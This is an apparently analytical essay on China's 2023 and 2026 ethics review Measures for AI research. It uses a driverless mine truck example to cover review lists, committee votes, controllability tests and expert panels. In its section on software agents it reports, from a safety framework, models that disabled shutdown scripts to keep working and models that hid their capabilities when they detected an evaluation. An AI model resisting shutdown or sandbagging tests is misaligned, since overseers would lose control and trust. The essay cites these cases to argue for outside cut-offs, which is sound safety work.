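The ethical guideline on driving automation research that MOST released on 23 July 2025 does not connect the two. Written by the AI ethics sub-committee of the national Ethics Commission, it adopts the scale from Level 0 to Level 5 and varies its requirements by level (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*, 2025), but it sorts vehicles by who is responsible for them. According to Wang's *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (2025), human drivers are responsible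 up to Level 2. At Levels 3 and 4, responsibility may lie with the driver, the developer or the manufacturer, depending on the situation. At Level 5, it generally lies with the automated system, although a person intervenes in special situations.

This grouping weakens the case for drawing the line at Level 4, since the guideline puts Levels 3 and 4 together. But a division made for assigning blame may not suit deciding what outside experts should see. Making the system responsible also conflicts with the 2021 Norms, which hold humans ultimately responsible, so Wang's summary may have lost a qualification. The guideline's concern for bystanders is more helpful for the mine. Li (2025), in *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving*, reports that the priority is to protect human life inside and outside the vehicle.

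The robot guidelines of November 2026 come closest to describing high autonomy. According to 温, they list continuous learning and self-adapting behaviour as features of highly autonomous robots. Under the guidelines, developers of such robots should monitor how learning affects human supervision, set up a dedicated oversight mechanism, and specify the limits of the machine's authority and when a person must confirm a decision.

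The driving scale and the robot guidelines can lead to opposite classifications. A Level 4 truck whose software stays fixed between updates is highly autonomous on the driving scale, but it lacks continued learning, the main feature in the robot guidelines. A robot arm that keeps learning has that feature even if it does nothing unaided and a technician approves each new movement. For a list concerned with danger, the driving scale seems the better starting point, because the danger to a person on the road is the same whether or not the truck keeps learning. Learning matters more for how long a classification stays valid.

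For systems that aren't vehicles, a committee could treat autonomy as high when a system carries out a whole task and its decisions take effect before someone who understands them could realistically step in. No official text adopts this test, but it fits both the driving levels and the robot guidelines' emphasis on confirmation points, and a committee can apply it to software as easily as to machines. An emergency brake on a truck with a human driver would not count as highly autonomous under this test, because it handles only one moment of the journey, even though it acts before the driver can step in.

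### Five projects

The table applies these readings to five projects.

| Project | Committee review? | Expert review? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless mine trucks | Yes | Yes | A driver who does most of the driving |
| Hospital triage model | Yes | Only if its ranking takes effect by itself | How closely nurses check the ranking |
| Warehouse scheduler | Usually | Usually not | Control over vehicles near people |
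| General chatbot for the public | Yes | Yes, under the public opinion entry, unless exempt | Use only inside one company |
| Software agent with access to a power plant's controls | Yes | Yes, if it can send commands | Read-only access, or approval of each command |

The mine trucks meet every part of the entry, because the company is developing software that drives them by itself near people on foot. The entry only requires that a risk exist, so the trucks qualify even though the mine is closed to the public. The closure reduces the number of people in danger, but the surveyor is still there.

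Expert review should probably come before the trials, despite the better objection that the trucks are not yet acting alone while a safety driver sits in each cab. The entry uses the word "capability" and covers development, which includes the trials. Both points count against waiting until shortly before the company removes the drivers. Early review could also save money, because if the experts want a different braking system, the company can change the design far more cheaply before it has built forty trucks.

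The hospital triage model estimates how urgently each patient in an emergency department needs a doctor. It needs committee review because a mistake can kill a patient and the developers train it on health records. If the software puts patients straight into the queue, the project is also on the list and needs expert review. It is not on the list if a nurse examines the patient, sees the model's suggestion and chooses the category, because the nurse then makes the decision.

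Most hospitals would probably choose something in between, where the software sets the queue and a nurse can change it. Wherever the queue moves without a nurse's approval, the stronger argument is that the software does more than advise, though some readers would call it advice because a qualified person has the last word. If the model ranks a man with an unusual heart attack as minor, he waits until somebody happens to notice him, and on a crowded night nobody rereads the files at the bottom of the queue. A hospital that disagrees could run the model on old cases and measure how often nurses catch its mistakes in the time they normally have.

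The warehouse scheduler assigns orders to workers and plans their routes between the shelves. Nobody approves each assignment, so its autonomy is arguably high, but it is less clear that the scenario qualifies. Every warehouse has forklifts and heavy boxes, and a schedule that leaves no time for rest can gradually injure people. The better reading is that the system's own decisions must be able to cause the harm fairly directly. Otherwise, almost any software that organises physical work would need expert review, including a rota for kitchen staff. An ordinary scheduler would therefore go only to the committee, whose criteria under the 2026 text include preventing "algorithmic exploitation" (算法压榨). If the same software also steers forklifts through aisles where people walk, it resembles the mine trucks and belongs on the list.

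A general chatbot needs committee review because it can spread falsehoods, demean people or give dangerous advice. It does not fit the entry on autonomy well, because it answers questions, the user decides what to do, and its developer did not aim it at a dangerous setting. Someone may still ask it about chest pain, but the words "aimed at" suggest that the entry does not cover every scenario a system might meet. A version built to adjust insulin doses would fit the entry better.

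The public opinion entry fits much better. It concerns a system's ability to influence opinion, whatever its developer intends, and a chatbot that millions of people consult about the news can influence what they believe. The project is probably on the list, although filing requirements for generative AI may exempt it from expert review. An assistant that only answers questions from one firm's staff about their holiday allowance can't influence public opinion in this way.

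The fifth project is a software agent, a program built on a language model that plans and carries out tasks using other software. An electricity company connects it to a power plant's control system, where it reads sensors and adjusts valves and output. An error could injure workers or black out a city, so the scenario qualifies on either meaning of 安全. It is harder to decide whose project this is. The firm that developed the underlying model sells it for many uses, such as office work and translation, and did not aim it at power plants. The electricity company should apply for review, even if it never altered the model, because connecting the model to the control system, writing the agent's instructions and testing the result are technology development.

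The kind of access an agent has matters as much as the model. An agent that can only read the sensors and write reports controls nothing, so its project needs review by the committee but not the panel. If an engineer must approve each command, readers could disagree about whether the project counts as highly autonomous. The robot guidelines include confirmation points, which suggests that approval lowers autonomy, but an engineer who receives two hundred requests in a shift may have no more real control than the hurried loan officer. The committee should also find out whether the control system blocks unapproved commands. If the agent is only instructed to ask first, it can still act alone, and the project belongs on the list.

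A project's classification can become outdated as the project changes. 刘 reports that the robot guidelines call for a new risk assessment after a major technical update, an added function, an increase in autonomy or a change of setting, and for a new review where necessary. The electricity company could follow the same practice. An agent that starts with read-only access and gains the ability to open a valve six months later is a different project for these purposes, even if the model is unchanged.

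### What a wrong classification costs

Putting a project on the list unnecessarily delays it and adds paperwork. The authority generally has 30 days to return the experts' opinion. After approval, the organisation has to register the project on the national platform, report on it every year, and normally undergo follow-up review at least every six months instead of every twelve. The warehouse operator could miss a busy season as a result. Reviewing shelf-scheduling systems also leaves a province's experts less time to review mine trucks.

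Leaving a listed project off is a breach, because Article 47 of the 2023 Measures covers carrying out listed work without passing both the committee's review and expert review. The greater harm may fall on people outside the organisation. If the mining company's committee decides that the trucks are not highly autonomous, the surveyor who walks the road loses the protection of having an outside panel examine whether they can stop on a wet ramp.

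Wrongly leaving a project off the list is also harder to notice than wrongly including it. A wrongly listed project goes before a provincial or ministerial panel, which can notice the mistake, but one wrongly left off does not have to appear on the national platform, because Article 44 requires registration only for listed projects. The committee that decides belongs to the company that would bear the delay. The company can ask a service centre for advice, but neither set of Measures provides a way to get an official ruling on a doubtful case. Until provinces write more detailed rules, a committee in real doubt about a system that could kill someone should treat it as listed, and should record its reasons whichever way it decides.

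## Reviewing a project and testing whether people can control it

An ethics committee reviews a project before the work begins, and can approve it, send it back for changes or refuse it. For a project on the review list, approval is preliminary until expert review. Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures gives the committee six criteria: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Controllability is especially hard to judge from paperwork, since a drawing of a stop button doesn't show whether the button works.

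### The committee and its vote

An organisation working in AI must have its own committee if its research is ethically sensitive, but neither set of Measures defines that term. The August 2025 draft by the Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology instead required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set one up. Under that test, a start-up could have avoided the duty by saying it lacked money or staff, while a large company might have needed a committee even for harmless research. The final text returned to the 2023 test of whether the research is ethically sensitive. The mining company develops software that drives heavy trucks near people, so it almost certainly needs a committee. Article 12 lets an organisation without a committee use a service centre, but leaves unclear whether this satisfies the duty to set one up.

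A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. Under the 2023 Measures, in CSET's translation, the committee must include specialists in the relevant technology, people with a background in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from other organisations. In ethnic minority regions such as Inner Mongolia, it must also include someone who knows local conditions. The 2026 AI Measures add that the committee should include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.

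At least five members must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the votes of two thirds of those present. The 2026 text repeats only the attendance rule, but the two-thirds rule still applies because Article 35 refers any gap to the 2023 Measures. A decision therefore needs four votes when five or six members attend, and five when seven attend. If five members attend and split three to two, they can neither approve nor refuse the project. Sending it back for changes also takes four votes, and the Measures contain no rule for breaking a deadlock.

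China's 2023 rules for medical research require more than half of all committee members to approve a project, however many attend. 周, 孙 and 周 explain that the drafters of the science-wide Measures changed this to suit organisations outside medicine, especially small ones and those with new committees. The change makes little difference in a committee of seven, where both rules require at least four votes. In a committee of fifteen, the medical rules require eight votes, but under the Measures four are enough if only five or six members attend.

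### What the project leader files

The application has three main parts:

- a project plan, covering the purpose, the organisations and people involved, the funding, how the algorithms work, where the data come from, the test methods, the planned hardware and software, and the expected uses and users;
- an assessment of the ethical risks, with measures for monitoring and early warning, a plan to control the risks and an emergency plan;
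- a written commitment to follow the rules on AI ethics and research integrity.

The project plan has to include test methods but not test results. The mining company could therefore describe how it will measure stopping distances before it has tested any trucks. The committee can still ask for results, because the 2026 list only sets out what an application "mainly" (主要) includes. The 2023 Measures also let a committee request any other material it considers necessary and call the applicant to the meeting to explain specific points.

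The August 2025 draft would have required the risk assessment to cover "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of the technology. The final text refers only to its expected application (预期应用), so the company could meet the wording without assessing misuse. For example, it could leave out the risk that a shift supervisor raises the trucks' speed limit to make up for lost time, or that a mechanic tapes over a faulty sensor to silence an alarm.

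One possible reason for the change is that nobody can list every way to abuse a general tool such as a chatbot. This reason is weaker for a fleet of trucks, whose operators are known and have familiar motives for misuse. A committee can still consider misuse under the controllability criterion, which covers interference with the system.

### Deadlines, appeals and service centres

The committee generally has 30 calendar days to decide from the day it accepts the application, so time spent collecting missing documents doesn't count. It may extend the deadline for a complex case if it sets a new one.

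The 2023 Measures let a committee approve a project with modifications or order a second review after modifications. The 2026 text lists only the second option, although the "and so on" (等) that ends the list could cover the first. Geopolitechs translates the listed option as "approval after modification", which omits the second review. If the committee tells the mining company to put the emergency stop on a separate circuit, a second review lets the committee check that the new circuit works before the trucks run.

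Some reviews don't need a full meeting. The chair can give a project to two or more members if its risks are no greater than those of everyday life. The same simplified procedure covers small changes to an approved project that do not increase its risks relative to its benefits, and follow-up reviews of projects that have not changed much. The case goes to a full meeting if the reviewers disagree, have doubts or reach a negative opinion. The mine truck project clearly needs a full meeting for its first review. Later, the company could probably use the simplified procedure for a new screen layout in the control room, but not for new braking software. In a public emergency, the committee generally has 72 hours for its review, and the 2023 Measures forbid using the emergency as an excuse to lower standards.

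A project leader who disagrees with a decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee or service centre. If the grounds are sufficient, that body must decide again within seven working days. Three days is short for a dispute about braking tests that may take weeks to repeat. The 2023 Measures set no deadline for appeals. Under both sets of Measures, only the applicant can appeal, so a surveyor who thinks the committee approved the trucks too easily can complain to the company or the authorities but has no right to a new vote.

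A developer who belongs to no organisation must use a service centre. Centres need written procedures and full-time staff able to review AI projects. However, Article 14 states only that they "may refer to" (可参考) the committee rules when they organise a review. Read literally, this wording would let a centre review the trucks with three people. Unlike the draft, the final text stops a centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert review of the same project.

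Organisations that work together may also recognise each other's reviews. If the truck manufacturer's committee has already approved the driving software, the mine could rely on that decision instead of repeating the review. This makes sense for questions such as how the developers obtained their training data, but less so for controllability, because a truck that stops well on the manufacturer's flat test track may not stop on the mine's steepest ramp, and the mine may have places where the radio signal drops out.

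### How the controllability criterion developed

Article 15(5) of the 2023 Measures requires algorithms, models and systems to comply with the principles of fairness, justice, transparency, reliability and controllability, but does not explain what makes a system controllable. The August 2025 draft divided controllability into parts that a committee could examine, and the final text kept them but changed some of the wording.

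| Subject | 2023 Measures | August 2025 draft | 2026 AI Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Systems are reliable | Systems withstand open environments, extreme conditions and disruption | Much the same |
| Human control | Systems are controllable | Users can control, guide and intervene in basic operations | Much the same |
| Monitoring | Monitoring of data security risks | Continuous monitoring and operation | A plan for continuous monitoring exists |
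| Emergencies | Response plans are reasonable | Timely remedies can be taken | A plan for handling emergencies exists |
| Logs | Not mentioned | Logs make it possible to find the faulty stage and who is responsible | Logs hold enough information to trace the whole chain |

The emergency requirement became weaker between the draft and the final text. Under the draft, the committee had to consider whether the developer could fix problems in time. Under Article 15(3) of the 2026 text, it considers whether the developer has drawn up a plan. A mining company with a well-written plan and a broken siren meets the final wording but not the draft wording. The committee must still consider whether the developer "can ensure" (能够保障) robustness and human control, so a plan to add a stop button later shouldn't be enough.

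A committee could also demand a workable emergency plan under Article 15(2) of the 2023 Measures, which requires such plans to be scientific, appropriate and operational. The draft repeated this requirement, but the 2026 text omits it. The company might argue that the 2026 text already deals with emergency plans and so leaves no gap for the older rule to fill. The committee has the better argument, because the two requirements are compatible and an emergency plan can't protect people unless it can be carried out.

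The human control part of the criterion covers "basic operations" (基本操作), which can be read two ways in the Chinese sentence. It could mean that users can influence the system's basic operations, such as a truck's steering and braking. It could also mean that users have a basic set of controls, in which case a developer could offer a few simple commands and leave everything else to the software. The criterion never mentions stopping the truck, but both readings should include it, since it is hard to think of a more basic way to intervene.

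The criterion covers control by users (使用者), who in the mine are the control room staff. It doesn't require a way for the surveyor to stop a truck, so it doesn't close the gap for bystanders in the 2021 Norms. A committee that wants her to be able to stop one can rely on the well-being criterion, under which the project's risks must be reasonable in relation to its benefits.

Article 15(5) of the 2026 text requires developers to keep logs with enough information about the data, algorithms, models and systems to make the whole chain traceable. In the draft, logs were meant to help people find the stage that failed and the party responsible. The final text omits this purpose, though its heading still refers to traceable responsibility. For a truck, useful logs would show when someone pressed the stop button, when the command arrived, when the brakes engaged and which version of the software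 was running. Without the arrival time, an investigator could not tell a slow radio link from slow brakes. The Measures set no minimum period for keeping the logs.

### Evidence a committee could demand

The 2026 text does not set a stopping time, a stopping distance or a number of tests, and it does not tie the criterion to any technical standard. Article 4 provides for a system of AI ethics standards, but until that exists, a committee has to assemble its own test from guidance. The most direct guidance is in the robot guidelines of November 2026, which call for people to be able to take over, pause, adjust or end what a robot is doing. A committee could ask the mining company to demonstrate each of these with a truck.

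The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, offers broader guidance in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes the principle that AI should always remain under human control. TC260 released this current version on 14 September 2026, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework isn't binding, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies in the television interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). An ethics committee can use it in the same way.

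For the mine, the most useful part of the Framework is its list of risks from AI that acts in the physical world. Something may block a sensor's view, the light may change suddenly, or someone may jam or fake a signal. Mistaken decisions, faulty control algorithms and broken hardware may injure people. One machine's failure may spread to others in its group. Each risk suggests a test, such as stopping a truck in thick dust, at sunrise with the sun in its cameras, or just ahead of another truck. The Framework also lists misuse as a risk, which gives the committee a reason to ask about the taped-over sensor.

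The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), called for efficient emergency management and control measures in AI systems that directly affect public safety or people's health. Like the criterion in the 2026 AI Measures, it does not specify how to establish that the measures work. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposes a stricter approach from outside China. He defines control as existing only where someone can notice that something is badly wrong, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and would personally face consequences for staying silent. To check this, he wants a named person, a date, a number and a stop that someone has used or tested. His approach does not bind Chinese committees, but it helps to distinguish a description of control from evidence of it.

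| Part of the criterion | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | A statement that the sensors work in all weather | Recorded stops in dust, rain and low sun, and with one sensor blocked |
| Human control | A drawing of the stop button | Timed stops by ordinary shift staff, including at night and with the radio link cut |
| Monitoring | A monitoring plan | The name of the person on duty, the number of trucks each person watches, and alarm records from a trial |
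| Emergencies | A written emergency plan | A drill in which the fleet stops, an ambulance gets through and the trucks restart safely |
| Logs | A policy on keeping logs | A reconstruction of one trial stop by somebody who wasn't there |

The number of tests matters as much as their variety. If a truck stops correctly in 20 trials out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit falls to 1 per cent. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real work, so 300 stops on one dry afternoon would prove much less. A committee can't realistically demand hundreds of trials in every kind of weather, but it can ask for more trials where failure would be worst.

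Review takes place before the work begins, so it is hard to demand test results from a new project. The mining company may need approval to run the trucks that would produce them. The committee could approve the project in stages, first allowing trials on a closed road, with dummies instead of people and a safety driver in each cab, and considering trials near workers only after seeing the results. Neither set of Measures describes staged approval, but both allow a committee to limit what it approves. Working beyond the approved scope breaches the 2023 Measures.

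Software agents need a different test. The Framework cites industry reports of models that were told to shut down but changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. It warns that such behaviour raises new problems for "interruptibility" (可中断性). When an electricity company connects an agent to a power plant, a stop that depends on the agent's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of control. Engineers should be able to cut the agent's access through an outside system that the agent has no permission to change. They should also test this halfway through a task to see whether commands the agent has already sent continue to run.

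Passing such a test isn't conclusive, because the Framework also describes models that detected they were being evaluated and hid their capabilities. This problem affects a cut-off outside the agent's reach less, since the cut-off should work even if the agent behaves differently in the test than in actual use.

### Stopping the mine truck

The figures in this example are invented. A loaded truck is travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres a second, when the surveyor steps out from behind a parked machine 40 metres ahead. An operator in the control room takes 2 seconds to react and press the stop button, and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to reach the brakes. The truck travels about 19 metres in those 2.3 seconds before it begins to slow down.

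The braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the speed in metres per second and a is the rate at which the truck slows. On a dry, level road, the truck slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs another 17 metres and stops about 37 metres from where it was when the surveyor appeared, leaving her about 3 metres. On a wet downhill ramp, it slows at half that rate and needs 54 metres in total.

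The table compares four arrangements on the wet ramp. In two of them, the truck detects the surveyor and applies its own brakes after half a second.

| Who stops the truck | Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 30 km/h | 19 m | 35 m | 54 m |
| Operator | 20 km/h | 13 m | 15 m | 28 m |
| Truck | 30 km/h | 4 m | 35 m | 39 m |
| Truck | 20 km/h | 3 m | 15 m | 18 m |

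In the first arrangement, the truck's stopping distance is 14 metres too long to avoid the surveyor. At 20 km/h the operator can stop the truck in time, but only if she is already watching the right screen. If she supervises ten trucks and needs six more seconds to notice the surveyor, the truck travels another 33 metres and hits the surveyor. Automatic braking at 30 km/h stops the truck about a metre from the surveyor, which isn't enough if the road is slightly steeper than expected. Only automatic braking at the lower speed leaves a comfortable margin.

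In that arrangement, software rather than a person saves the surveyor. Human control is still necessary, because the sensors may fail to recognise her, and a person who sees the danger may then be her only protection. The criterion also lists robustness and human control separately, so strength in one shouldn't excuse weakness in the other. Automatic braking is evidence of robustness, but the company must still show that its staff can stop a truck when the software gets something wrong.

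A design that sends every stop command through the driving software should fail. It works on an ordinary day, but if the software freezes, the button freezes too. A design with the following features should pass, provided that trials confirm the distances:

- The trucks slow to 20 km/h on wet ramps and brake automatically for people.
- The stop button reaches the brakes by a route that bypasses the driving software.
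- A truck brakes by itself if it loses contact with the control room for one second, during which it covers 5.6 metres at 20 km/h.
- People on foot carry a device that stops any truck close to them, the vehicles behind it slow down, and only the control room can restart it.

The committee should also ask how often the trucks stop unnecessarily. If gaps in the radio signal halt a truck on the ramp ten times a day, its operators will be tempted to lengthen the one-second limit or switch it off. The truck may then have no working protection a few months after passing its tests.

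### How review can fail

The company that wants the trucks also sets up, staffs and pays for the committee that reviews them. Both sets of Measures require the company to protect the committee's independence, and the 2023 text requires members to judge impartially and withdraw if they have a conflict of interest. These duties help, but an engineer on the committee who votes to delay the trucks may still have to deal with the manager who promised them by spring.

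Outside members have less to lose, but the Measures do not set a minimum number of them. If five people attend and only one is an outsider, the four employees can approve the project without her. Blocking approval takes two votes at a meeting of five, and three at a meeting of six or seven. The quorum rule may not guarantee that any outsider attends, because Article 14 of the 2026 text requires members from the categories in Article 10, which names only professional backgrounds. Article 10 also refers to the 2023 rules on membership, so a committee could read it more broadly. Since each committee writes its own charter, it can settle the matter by appointing at least three outsiders and requiring enough of them to attend to block a decision.

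A committee can meet the rules and still lack the expertise to review a project. A specialist in language models counts as an expert in AI technology but may know nothing about the brakes of a loaded truck. The committee can invite outside advisers who have no stake in the project, but they can't vote. 周, 孙 and 周 reported in 2024 that China lacked ethics specialists and that most companies in AI and other emerging fields had no committee. Service centres can share a few experts among many small firms, but they need suitable staff too, and a centre that depends on fees from the companies it reviews may hesitate to reject their projects.

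Committees may also accept documents in place of tests. 周, 孙 and 周 describe how research organisations, rushing to meet grant application deadlines, had committees stamp documents they had not had time to examine. Some projects did not get a proper review after winning the grant either. The 2026 text could encourage this habit in AI, because a committee can confirm that monitoring and emergency plans exist without testing whether they work.

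Officials involved with the AI safety framework have acknowledged a similar weakness. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the internet regulator's data and technology centre says that regular professional testing of safety guardrails still needs to be developed. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes combining self-assessment by companies with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators, and updating the tests as the technology changes. For the mine, this could mean that an outside engineer chooses the day and place of a braking test, so that the company can't prepare one truck specially for it. The ethics review rules do not require such a visit, but a committee can ask for one before it votes.

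Software may do some of the committees' paperwork. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes a system built on a language model and trained on ethics rules and expert feedback. It identifies ethical risks, checks whether an application is complete, answers questions and drafts review reports. The university launched the first version in 2025 for basic research. The second, released in July 2026, focuses on medical AI and responds to the 2026 AI Measures. Fudan is testing it in its research office and at a national test base for medical AI led by Zhongshan Hospital. The system can run on an organisation's own computers, which helps protect confidential research and patient data.

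Fudan presents Mirror as an assistant to ethics committees, not a replacement. That is sensible, particularly as its announcement gives no figures for how often the system misses a risk or raises a false alarm. A committee that signs Mirror's draft report without reading the application has handed Mirror the judgement that the Measures assign to the committee. The system seems most useful for a project such as the hospital triage model, which falls within the field its developers have concentrated on. They have not calibrated it for transport or mining. It might detect that the mining company's application lacks an emergency plan, but it couldn't establish whether a truck stops on a wet ramp unless the application included test results.

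## Taking a listed project to an outside expert panel

Once the ethics committee has given a listed project such as the mine trucks its preliminary approval, the organisation must apply for expert review. The experts can stop a project that the committee favoured, but they cannot overturn a refusal, because refused projects do not go to a panel.

### Where to apply and what to send

The project leader applies for the first review, but the organisation applies for expert review. If several organisations work together, the lead organisation applies for all of them. The 2023 Measures direct applications to the province or the relevant national department but do not specify which organisations should use which. Article 22 of the 2026 AI Measures settles most cases. Central enterprises (state-owned companies directly under the central government) apply to the relevant department of the State Council,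 as do universities, research institutes and medical institutions directly under central Party and state bodies. All other organisations apply to their province.

A privately owned mining company therefore applies to its provincial department. It is less clear where a subsidiary of a central enterprise should apply for a mine it owns, because the article doesn't mention subsidiaries. The article also doesn't specify which national department is relevant for a mine. MIIT leads on AI ethics, but other departments deal with energy and mine safety. The company should ask before it applies, since neither text covers what happens to an application sent to the wrong office.

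A joint project may be reviewed by a panel far from its site. Under the 2023 Measures, the application goes to the authority where the lead organisation is located. If the truck manufacturer leads the project from a coastal province and the mine is in Inner Mongolia, experts on the coast may have to judge a ramp they have never seen. The partners could also choose a lead organisation because its province is lenient. 周, 孙 and 周 suggest that several provincial departments could organise a review together. That would suit this project, but neither set of Measures provides for it.

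The company sends the panel its project papers, the committee's preliminary opinion and anything else the authority requests. For the project papers, the 2026 text refers to the list in the 2023 Measures, which differs from the one the company used for its first application. The 2023 list includes a conflict-of-interest declaration and details of the staff's ethics training but doesn't specifically mention algorithms or test methods, so it is sensible to send everything on both lists.

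The authority's power to request more material could make a large difference. For example, a provincial department could ask for records of every braking trial, giving the panel more to review than the company's description of how it planned to test its trucks.

### The panel and its vote

The Chinese text of Article 28 requires a panel of at least five members in total, including experts in technology, ethics and law, so three engineers, an ethicist and a lawyer would be enough. CSET's translation can be read as requiring five technical experts in addition to the experts in ethics and law. The technical members must have high academic standing in a field related to the project. For the trucks, the department should look for someone who understands brakes as well as someone who understands driving software, because a panel whose technical members are all computer scientists could satisfy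 the article and still miss the main danger on a wet ramp.

Provinces have been building pools of experts for this work. According to 周, 孙 and 周, Sichuan's science department asked other departments and research institutions to nominate people with a senior professional title or a doctorate, a good record of integrity and knowledge of ethics rules. It preferred candidates with training or experience in ethics review. A pool makes it quicker to form a panel, but a province may have only two or three specialists in autonomous mining vehicles, and those specialists may well have worked with the vehicles' manufacturers.

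Members of the committee that gave the first opinion can't sit on the panel. Experts must also declare any direct interest in the matter, follow the rules on withdrawal and keep what they learn confidential. The Measures don't define a direct interest. The term surely covers a professor whose laboratory receives money from the truck manufacturer, but probably not one who once supervised the company's chief engineer, even though the second professor may find it just as hard to vote against the project. 周, 孙 and 周 doubt that self-discipline is enough when a project's expected returns are high, and recommend stricter controls on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A department could at least check who funds each expert's research.

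The panel either approves or disapproves, and either opinion needs the support of two thirds of all its experts. An ethics committee counts only the members who attend, but an expert who misses the panel's vote has the same effect as one who votes against the proposed opinion. Panels of five and six both need four votes, so agreement is slightly easier to reach in a panel of six. A panel of five that splits three to two has no valid opinion. As with a divided committee, the Measures contain no rule for breaking the deadlock, and the project can't go ahead in the meantime.

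The Measures also don't provide for conditional approval. If the experts would accept the trucks with a different braking circuit, they have to disapprove the current design or persuade the company to change it before they vote. 周, 孙 and 周 propose allowing approval with conditions or after necessary changes, modeled on China's rules for clinical research on stem cells. This would save time on small defects, but disapproval is safer for a serious defect because it sends the new design back through review.

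### What the experts judge

Under Article 29 of the 2023 Measures, the experts judge the committee's preliminary opinion and don't have to test the system. They first check whether the opinion complies with laws, administrative regulations, other national provisions and ethics requirements. For the trucks, this should include whether enough committee members attended, whether two thirds of them agreed and whether they considered controllability. "Ethics requirements" is broad enough to include the 2021 Norms, so a panel could object to an opinion that never considered whether people can suspend the trucks, even though the AI Measures don't cite the Norms.

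The experts also check whether the opinion was reasonable. The committee must have assessed the risks and safeguards fully and appropriately, "taking into account the requirements of technology development and the actual situation" of Chinese science and technology. This phrase can loosen or tighten the standard. If no Chinese supplier makes a sensor that works in thick dust, the company could argue that demanding one is unreasonable. If several suppliers sell one and the company chose a cheaper camera, the experts could find that the committee accepted too weak a safeguard.

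The lenient reading is risky because a person struck by a truck is hurt just as badly when better sensors aren't available, and the standard doesn't set a minimum level of safety below which a project must fail. The state of the market affects which safeguards are feasible, but a panel can still protect the surveyor without demanding impossible technology, for example by requiring that the trucks stay off the road in thick dust. An opinion that approved driving in those conditions without a working sensor would be hard to call reasonable.

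### How much a second look can catch

The best reason to regard expert review as a real second check is that the company doesn't choose the experts. A provincial department convenes them, and they don't answer to the manager who wants the trucks running by spring. They can require the committee and the engineers to explain themselves, examine anything else they consider necessary, and conduct the review in any "appropriate manner" (适当方式), which could include a visit to the mine. 周, 孙 and 周 call expert review the soul of the list system and describe a shift in the final say from organisations to experts and the public.

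This is fair about experts but too generous about the public. The panel has no seat for the people a project puts at risk, and the Measures don't require anyone to publish the panel's opinion. The surveyor can't ask for an expert review, attend one or find out how the experts voted.

The same articles can also be read to mean that the panel checks only documents. The company and its committee prepare the file, and an "appropriate manner" could equally mean reading that file at home. The province has 30 days to find the experts, collect their declarations, hold a vote and reply, which leaves little time for trials on a haul road. 周, 孙 and 周 note that comparable bodies in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States review high-risk research directly, and that the results help decide whether it receives funding. They suggest site inspections in China where necessary, and expect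 panels to apply uneven standards at first because nobody has much experience with this kind of review.

How much a desk review can catch depends on what is wrong with the file. Suppose the committee approved the trucks after twenty successful stops on a dry, level track. The experts can see without driving a truck that this evidence doesn't cover the wet ramp, and they should disapprove. Or suppose the file gives a braking distance of 8 metres on the wet ramp at 20 km/h. Using the formula d = v²/2a, that distance implies a deceleration of about 1.9 metres per second squared, almost as good as the 2 metres per second squared that the trucks achieve on a dry, level road. A brake specialist would doubt the figure and ask how the company had measured it.

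A false figure that looks plausible is much harder to detect. If the company tested empty trucks, recorded them as loaded and reported 15 metres, the figure would match the experts' expectations. They would probably need to see the original records or watch a trial to discover the error. Expert review is therefore a weak check on bad evidence, although it is a real check on careless or biased reasoning. A panel can strengthen the check on evidence by asking for a test on the ramp, but the Measures leave that choice to the experts.

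### After the panel votes

The committee, or the service centre that carried out the first review, makes the final decision "according to" (根据) the panel's opinion. A disapproval by the panel is in practice a veto, because the penalty provisions make it a breach to carry out a listed project that has not passed expert review. Without those provisions, "according to" might allow a committee to consider a disapproval and still approve the project.

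The panel's approval probably leaves the committee more freedom than a rejection would. If a truck's brakes fail in a workshop the day after the panel votes, the committee shouldn't have to approve the project based on an opinion that predates the failure. The committee could also add restrictions, such as a lower speed on wet ramps, since these reduce risks the experts have already accepted.

The Measures provide no direct appeal against the panel. According to the industry ministry's explanation, the appeal comes after the final decision. The mining company could then argue to its committee that the experts had misread the braking data, but the committee can't overturn the experts' opinion. At most, the committee could ask the province to have the experts reconsider. The company would usually do better to correct the design and start a new review.

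Geopolitechs calls the whole process "quasi-administrative approval". The term fits expert review well, because a public authority convenes the panel and the project can't proceed without its consent. It fits less well for unlisted projects, where the company's own committee decides and no official has to agree.

### The exemption for services that already file

Some listed projects don't need expert review because another regulator already covers their ethics. Article 34 of the 2023 Measures exempts a listed activity if the state controls it through administrative approval or similar measures, and if meeting ethical requirements is a condition of approval or the regulator supervises compliance with them. The exemption suits, for example, a clinical trial whose approval already depends on an ethics check, since a second panel might only repeat that check.

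Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures applies the exemption to AI and lists registration and filing as well as approval. It also lists three fields: deep synthesis (technology for generating or altering text, images, sound and video), recommendation algorithms, and generative AI services. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology says the exemption will reduce the compliance burden on companies. Its August 2025 draft contained almost the same wording, so the consultation changed little here.

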